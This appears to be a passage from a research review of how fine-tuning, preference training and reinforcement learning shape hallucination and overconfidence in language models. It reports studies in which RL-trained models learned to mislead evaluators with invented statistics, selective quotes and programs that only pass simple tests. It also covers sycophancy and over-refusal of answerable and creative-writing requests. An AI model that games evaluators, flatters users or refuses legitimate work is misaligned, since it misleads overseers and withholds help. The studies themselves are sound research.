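*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) still used TruthfulQA. On the multiple-choice version, it reports 58.2% for the official assistant version of Qwen3 4B and 54.4% for the base model after a small amount of ordinary SFT. These scores cannot be compared with GPT-3's 58%, because the multiple-choice version measures the probability a model gives to ready-made answers. The questions have also been public since 2021, so recent models may have trained on them. The claim that larger models are less truthful is based on models from 2021 and earlier, nearly all of which had not been post-trained as assistants.

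### Schulman's argument about guessing

SFT may also cause hallucinations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model on answers it has not already learned teaches it to guess, while training it to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer teaches it to withhold information.

Suppose a contractor looks up Ilse Marwede's birthday and writes "3 May 1884" as the example answer. A base model whose pretraining data didn't mention Marwede cannot learn from this correct answer how to find other obscure birthdays, but it can learn to answer such questions with a date. "I don't know" would suit this model but not a larger one whose pretraining data included Marwede. The contractor usually can't tell which kind of model will train on the answer. Training on another assistant's replies has the same problem, which may be one reason why Gudibande and colleagues'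 imitation models acquired ChatGPT's tone without its accuracy.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

To test the argument, researchers first have to establish what a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's base model PaLM 2-S short questions about people, places and works. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 170 answers to it, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

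The model fitted examples of unknown facts much more slowly than examples of known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy up to that point. As the model learned them, accuracy fell. Test accuracy was about 0.8 points lower for every 10% of the dataset that consisted of unknown examples the model had learned, and about 0.7 points higher for every 10% that consisted of known examples it had learned.

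Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on facts that the base model had reliably known fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The most useful examples were facts that the base model got right only some of the time. Training on these gave 69.9% accuracy on similar facts, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. SFT can therefore make stored facts easier to retrieve, as well as change the model's style.

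Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table compares training with and without this replacement when half of the examples were unknown, using rates calculated from their reported figures.

| Training answer to unknown questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer, best stopping point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The true answer, after 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
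| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know", after 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

At the best stopping point, the new labels reduced wrong answers by 35 percentage points and right answers by seven. They also made long training less harmful, since the accuracy of the answers the model did give stayed at 61.8%.

Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know reduced its accuracy even on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For instance, learning where obscure places are located could increase errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without any basis in its knowledge. But their test questions mixed facts the model knew with facts it did not, so a rise in errors could also mean that the model had lost some of what it knew.

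### Wrong answers resemble the fine-tuning answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what models say when they do not know. They reasoned that a model cannot easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, but can still reduce its loss with a single "blind guess" that suits all of them as well as possible:

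$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $L$ is the loss. In SFT, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this guess on any unfamiliar question it was later given.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For unfamiliar questions in the training data, the right answer was B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model favoured the right letter when the material was familiar. The less familiar the material, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% for B and 50% for C. A model trained on data in which all four letters were equally common moved towards 25% for each as the material became less familiar.

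A second experiment, on trivia, tested both halves of Schulman's argument. One model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. Another was trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only, and it learned to give that response mainly to unfamiliar questions. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" examples, but for questions chosen at random. It gave that response about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones, and so withheld answers it could have given. The last two models therefore differed because only the second model's "I don't know" examples were matched to what the model didn't know.

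This comes close to directly demonstrating learned guessing, at least for short answers to wholly unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account is less clear when a model has partial knowledge.

### How new facts damage old ones

A habit of guessing explains a model's errors about unfamiliar people better than it explains why a model would forget something it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts that the base model had reliably known.

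Accuracy on these other facts reached 93% within two passes, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, were 11 to 12 points less accurate than when trained on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that the small model had known only unreliably, from 64% to 43%.

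The researchers prevented most of the loss with self-distillation. They froze a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continued training with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities, much like the drift penalty in RLHF. The loss shrank to about two points, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty.

#### Names and random identifiers

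Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The model might have learned to guess, run out of room for facts, or had new facts interfere with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the questions, countries and number of facts were the same, and the model learned all the facts.

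Learning a million facts about name-like places lowered accuracy on known places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about identifiers lowered it by no more than four. Both sets should have done similar damage if learning to answer unknown questions made the model careless in general, or if storage had run out and new facts were displacing old ones.

The researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters and measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the altered names were to those of real cities. These intermediate cases showed intermediate similarity.

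| Kind of invented place | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name made of real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the order. Suppose the network represents each place by a vector $k$ and each country by a vector $u$, and stores all its facts in one shared matrix. A small training step on a new fact then changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

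$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_{\text{new}}$ represents the country in the new fact, and $\bar{u}$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the last factor, the overlap between the two places. If enough such changes add up, Greece overtakes Italy. An identifier pushes just as hard, but its overlap with Milan is small. The equation predicts which kinds of name do more damage, but not how many points a model will lose.

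#### What the identifier test leaves open

The result is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting, but weaker evidence against learned guessing. The graded results would also fit a model that learned to guess about things that look like identifiers and did not extend the habit to things that look like names. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore do not measure whether SFT makes a model more willing to invent an answer to a question it could never answer. Schulman's claim about such questions may still be right, and Kang and colleagues' results support it.

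The forgetting may also be modest in ordinary SFT. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on known facts first rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to just under 80%. This was 2.6 points below the starting level, or about six questions on a 229-question test. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85%.

#### Does the damage come from attention?

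Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a different mechanism. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as a person's university, came up only for people absent from the earlier training data. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people who were in that data. The model's attention to the person's name also decreased, and it relied more on the surrounding words. Keeping the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values during training prevented much of the damage.

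The errors spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Training a model on facts it did not know in one reasoning task lowered its accuracy by 17 to 19 points on similarly worded tasks, whether or not they had the same meaning, and by six to seven points on tasks with different wording. Ending the training with facts the model already knew repaired most of the harm, including for kinds of fact that the final examples did not cover.

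Other evidence links forgetting to the feed-forward layers, which seem to store most facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on new people, recall of facts about the old ones quickly deteriorated, although attention patterns remained stable. They reproduced the effect in a toy network without attention. Kaplan and colleagues found that updating only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as updating everything. Updating only the attention layers caused almost none, because the model learned hardly any new facts.

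The two accounts are compatible. Attention can shift even if its own parameters stay fixed, because it works on what the other layers produce. However, shared wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the questions about random identifiers had exactly the same wording as those about invented names and did little harm.

### Removing claims that the model cannot recall

If SFT answers containing facts the model doesn't know make it less factual, developers could remove those facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called FLAME. For prompts that ask for knowledge, they replaced the human-written answers with the base model's own, on the assumption that a model will mostly write what it knows. They also found that training on answers written with the help of retrieved documents made the model less factual, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to the new facts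 in those documents.

Becker and colleagues introduced a more selective method, Recall Rewrite. It splits each human-written answer into claims, and GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the human-written answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

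They applied this to 3,468 example conversations and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the result. About 79% of the factual claims passed the test. The next table shows how the models did when asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. It includes an earlier method, UNIT-cut, which drops claims to which the base model assigns low probability. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

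| Training answers | Share of claims supported | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

FLAME did not help, probably because the base model's own answers contain many false claims and training on them reinforces the errors. Becker and colleagues tested only FLAME's SFT stage, but the method also changes the preference training that follows.

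Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims by more than three quarters and supported ones by half. Almost all of the lost supported claims were due to refusals. In the biographies it did write, the model averaged about ten supported claims, the same as after ordinary SFT, but only eight unsupported claims instead of eighteen. Some of that improvement comes from selection, since most of the model's refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

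Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. If a supported claim earns one point and an unsupported one loses $L$ points, UNIT-cut beats ordinary SFT at almost any $L$, since it removes about 2,900 unsupported claims and only 18 supported ones. Recall Rewrite overtakes UNIT-cut once $L$ exceeds about 0.6. Above about 1.3, even Recall Rewrite scores less than a model that refuses every request. FActScore, another common measure, does not show this trade, because refusals count as fully supported. Recall Rewrite raised FActScore from 34% to 76%.

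The model also refused when it should not have. On a set of questions, half of which contained made-up concepts, it declined 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. But judging from the published figures, it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. Some of those refusals may be appropriate, since a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question. Missing knowledge hardly explains why it also declined 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, mostly for creative writing.

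#### A controlled test of Schulman's claim

Recall Rewrite shortens the answers, removes unknown claims and adds refusals all at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a further experiment that varied only which factual claims the ordinary answers contained. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Share of claims supported | Refusals in 500 biographies | Supported claims |
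|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse often. This supports Schulman's argument on the questions that Kaplan and colleagues leave out. Answers that go beyond the model's knowledge seem to cancel what it could learn from the refusals, and making half of the claims unknown was almost as harmful as making all of them unknown. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the training answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer.

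A developer might prefer to keep doubtful claims and make the model less sure of them. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) add a penalty to SFT when the model gives a high probability to the wording of a poorly supported fact. They report that this method does better than ordinary SFT on factual tests and that general abilities remain competitive.

Later training stages can also teach a model to refuse, with less loss of useful information. Becker and colleagues tested the published versions of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on the same biographies. After SFT, the model refused nine requests, and 31% of its claims were supported. After DPO, it refused 200 requests, the supported share rose to 46%, and the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230. Reinforcement learning with checked answers then raised the supported share to 52% and refusals to 229, but the number of supported claims fell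 to 4,860.

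## Studies of how readers and raters judge confident answers

Preference training pushes a model towards the answers people choose, so its effect on the model's confidence depends partly on how people react to confident answers. Raters choose between answers, and their choices become training data, while readers decide whether to believe the answers they get.

### How often assistants express doubt

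*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied both readers and raters, but first measured how often assistants expressed doubt. In 2023 the researchers put 284 MMLU questions to nine assistants from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. They sorted phrases about certainty into "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and "weakeners", such as "maybe", and counted an answer with neither as a plain statement.

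When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of the answers indicated a level of certainty. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking explicitly for a level of certainty raised it to 65%. Across these more elaborate prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, but the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant used more weakeners.

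Answers with a strengthener (a phrase expressing certainty) were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with a weakener (a phrase expressing doubt) and 75% expected from random guessing. Answers worded more confidently were therefore right more often, but the wording greatly overstated their accuracy, so a reader who took "I'm certain" literally would often be misled. The token probabilities of many post-trained models are similarly overconfident, although higher probabilities still go with more accurate answers.

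The 5% figure is the closest to ordinary use, but it comes from a single prompt, and multiple-choice questions give a model little opportunity to hedge.

### How far readers rely on plain and emphatic answers

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game about little-known capital cities to test how people react to such phrases. Participants saw a question and only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Each of the 25 participants, all in the United States, made 106 of these choices.

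Participants relied on the assistant, Marvin, nearly 90% of the time both when it expressed certainty and when it stated an answer plainly. When it expressed uncertainty, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An assistant can therefore mislead people as much with plain statements as with claims of certainty. Plain statements made up 95% of the answers to the basic prompt.

In later versions of the game, participants saw Marvin's whole answer and received feedback on each decision over 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They decided correctly 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and only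 86% in the later ones, even though Marvin's wording matched its accuracy by then. A third group saw five hesitant right answers instead and recovered almost completely, from 66% to 98%.

In the early rounds, the second group relied on 81% of the confident answers, of which 66% were right. Under the game's scoring, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns about a third of a point on average, so it was worth doing, although Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. The later rounds are better evidence of harm, because participants were losing points they could have had. The groups were small, though, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as likely spammers, so people in general may do worse.

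### Conversational style and belief in false answers

A reply's conversational style can also make people trust it more. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one of several prepared questions and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the more conversational version more credible.

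Liao and Sundar argue that a conversational style increases trust by suppressing the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. Each person saw a randomly assigned style, so the style did cause the difference in trust. But every reply was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or just makes them trust everything a little more. Testing this would require accurate replies in both styles as well. If readers then found a chatty assistant that made errors as credible as a curt, accurate one, the chatty style would have offset the errors' effect on credibility, but readers might still have noticed the errors.

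Each of these participants had either no way to check the reply, a small warning icon, a button they had to press to continue, or a button they could ignore. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button pressed it. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the check itself may explain only part of their lower trust.

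Different kinds of friendliness seem to have different effects. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm, even though they had fact-checking tools. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report the opposite effect for politeness, in an experiment that used a difficult quiz. Warmth and politeness are different qualities, so the results need not conflict, but they are evidence against a simple rule that pleasant assistants are more misleading.

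Readers also differ greatly in how much they check and trust a chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always check them and others never do. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. How credible they found its answers depended mainly on the reader. Younger people, those already familiar with ChatGPT and those who accepted the scientific consensus trusted it more. Answers with a positive tone and richer content were also rated more credible, but this is a correlation, because the tone of each reply varied with the conversation.

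### Confidence labels and sources

If readers take a plain statement as a confident one, developers could attach an explicit signal to each answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examined such signals through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous month. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. The interviews suggest that people would also interpret a rating in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had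 already checked its answer.

Each participant in the experiment studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question concerned a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or sources combined with confident or doubtful wording, either below or within the answer. A control group saw the answer alone.

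Participants first rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the averages were:

| | Average perceived accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers marked as low confidence | 3.62 |

The chatbot's declared confidence therefore affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. Wrong answers still scored, on average, well above the middle of the scale.

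Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones, and the differences between types of indicator disappeared. Overall, trust dropped more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence, at least partly because it had started higher.

Indicators could still be useful even though the effect disappeared. Once people know that an answer is wrong, they can learn nothing more about it from a label, but chatbot users seldom see the correct answer on the next screen. The experiment also doesn't test whether accurate labels would help, because wrong answers were as likely as right ones to have high-confidence labels, and each participant saw only one conversation. In Marvin's game, where people could learn over many rounds that the wording was reliable,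 they used it almost perfectly.

### What people learn without feedback

Feedback may be essential to that learning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Students in a trial run had got 47% of these right, slightly worse than chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how persuasive the model had become.

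When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a good record gave the model no advantage. People tended to rely heavily on the model from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence of errors, rather than starting out wary and gradually coming to trust a reliable model.

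The model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only with participants who had already been confident in their own answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. These models had instructions to argue for a particular answer, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary requests. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how little people can infer about an assistant's accuracy from talking to it.

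Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. People who received wrong answers from an AI were right a third as often as people who answered without AI, but more than twice as confident, according to a July 2026 Hungarian news article, PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*.

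A rater who compares two answers for a preference dataset is in much the same position as the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback. Unless the rater looks up the facts, a confident wrong answer can seem as good as a confident correct one.

### What raters reward

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty (strengtheners) and uncertainty (weakeners). Developers had used these datasets, which included WebGPT's comparisons and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, to train an open-source reward model.

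| | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contains a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones. They chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Hedges and emphatic phrases were both slightly more common in rejected answers. The data therefore show a bias against expressed doubt rather than a preference for emphasis. But readers rely on plain statements as much as on emphatic ones, so a model that simply dropped its hedges would sound confident to them.

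A weakness of the audit is that raters may have been rejecting errors rather than the hedging itself, since models in Zhou and colleagues' own tests were right less often when they hedged.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) deliberately varied the assertiveness and complexity of generated answers. Raters preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected which errors they reported, so asking raters to mark errors instead of giving an overall preference doesn't fully remove the influence of tone. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error, but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

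Raters may also reward agreement, which could encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) labelled answers in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset by features such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. It then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to raters' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. These two preferences conflict when a user is mistaken, and the averages don't show which prevails in a particular case.

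*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines whether raters reward agreement, using Anthropic's data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. It takes into account whether the user's claim was valid, because agreement is appropriate when the user is right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Cheng and colleagues, whose work the paper summarises, found more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets, but these differences were also small. The newer results point in the same direction as the earlier one, but they make rater preference a weaker explanation for sycophantic assistants.

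Small biases could still matter, because reinforcement learning can amplify them. Suppose raters choose the plain version of an answer over a hedged one 54% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the plain version's reward is then 0.16 higher. If the starting model uses the two versions equally often, the plain version makes up 58% of replies with $\beta = 0.5$ and 83% with $\beta = 0.1$ in the exact solution of the RLHF objective. This assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches its optimum.

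The audits and the experiments with raters can't show that raters' bias against hedging makes models sound more confident, because they don't compare models trained on different judgements. Zhou and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from three GPT-3 models, one before post-training, one after SFT and one after RLHF. The first two used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way, and the open-source reward model scored hedged openings lower than plain ones. The pattern fits a bias that begins with raters and passes through the reward model. But, as in other before-and-after comparisons, the RLHF models had also trained for longer and on other data, which could also explain the difference.

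## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the reward

The overconfidence that often follows post-training could come from human feedback, from reinforcement learning itself, or from any reward that does not depend on confidence. Before-and-after comparisons, including the Mistral one, cannot separate these explanations, so experiments that vary the reward and keep most other things fixed are more informative.

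### Reward models prefer high confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' judgments. They used RewardBench, a dataset of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and added a random confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9", to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score between 7 and 10 to the copy with a score between 0 and 3. They did so for both the better and the worse answers.

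Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models must have learned this preference from something else. Raters' bias against hedged wording is a plausible source, but Leng and colleagues did not trace where the preference came from.

They then corrected the reward in two ways. One was to fine-tune the reward model on answers with random scores, so that it learned to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

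$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 points to an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from one that scores one point below. Neither correction uses known answers, so both rely on the reward model's scores as a substitute for correctness.

The table averages the published results over six question sets, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. ECE is in percentage points.

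| Training | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Llama 3 8B, ECE | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 42.6 | 55.2% | 39.6 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 41.1 | 55.7% | 40.1 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, ordinary reward model | 53.8% | 45.9 | 55.4% | 41.1 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, corrected reward model | 54.4% | 37.5 | 55.7% | 32.7 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, corrected calculation | 53.6% | 33.4 | 55.1% | 35.3 |

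Ordinary PPO hardly changed calibration on average, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. The ordinary PPO prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect training. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, the choice of reward model changed ECE by about eight points for both language models, without reducing accuracy. This is direct evidence that a reward model fitted to human preferences can make a language model overconfident.

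The corrections mostly lowered confidence that was uniformly too high. For Llama, average AUROC was 0.55 after SFT, 0.51 after PPO with confidence prompts and the ordinary reward model, and 0.56 with the corrected model. The correction therefore kept PPO from making Llama's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, but barely improved on SFT.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

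A model can also become more convincing without saying how confident it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

For one task, a version of Llama 2 7B that had undergone SFT read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers then trained it using PPO with one of two reward models. The general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and the task-specific one on human judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five evaluators were given the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision.

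The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. A pilot study had shown that people relied on simple tests like these.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
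|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs that evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so they had not become careless.

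Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations as support. Its faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, typically three to five.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the effect. The effect also occurs without a reward model fitted to human ratings, since the reward for programs came from an automatic check. In all three cases, the model could receive the reward for an output that only looked right.

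The evaluators' working conditions made this effect more likely, because few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but the raters who supply preference data are often in a hurry too. The experiment shows that RLHF can make answers more persuasive. It doesn't show that RLHF changes calibration, because it measured the evaluators' beliefs rather than the model's confidence.

### Same questions, different objectives

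In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each on the same data from seven benchmarks. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other permitted labels. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

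| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.81 | 16.3 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.81 | 13.5 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.79 | 11.7 |

The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, which helps explain why SFT did so well. If a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time, next-token loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. But if the reward is 1 for the right word and 0 for the wrong one, a model that says "Yes" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always says "Yes" gets 0.70. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 100%.

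Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 16.3 points. More reinforcement learning slightly reduced the ECE, mainly because accuracy rose. The experiment shows that SFT can correct a model's miscalibration on tasks similar to those used in the SFT, but it does not show what caused the miscalibration.

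Xie and colleagues tested the repair by having the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that triggered a lookup rose only from 25% to 31% for the starting model, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 100%. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so developers could choose how cautious the model should be. The source of the SFT answers also affected accuracy. Training on the original solutions to school mathematics problems reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%.

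Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the effect of post-training on a model's confidence depends on when confidence is measured. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions. The second was reinforcement learning with a reward based only on correctness. The third was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them.

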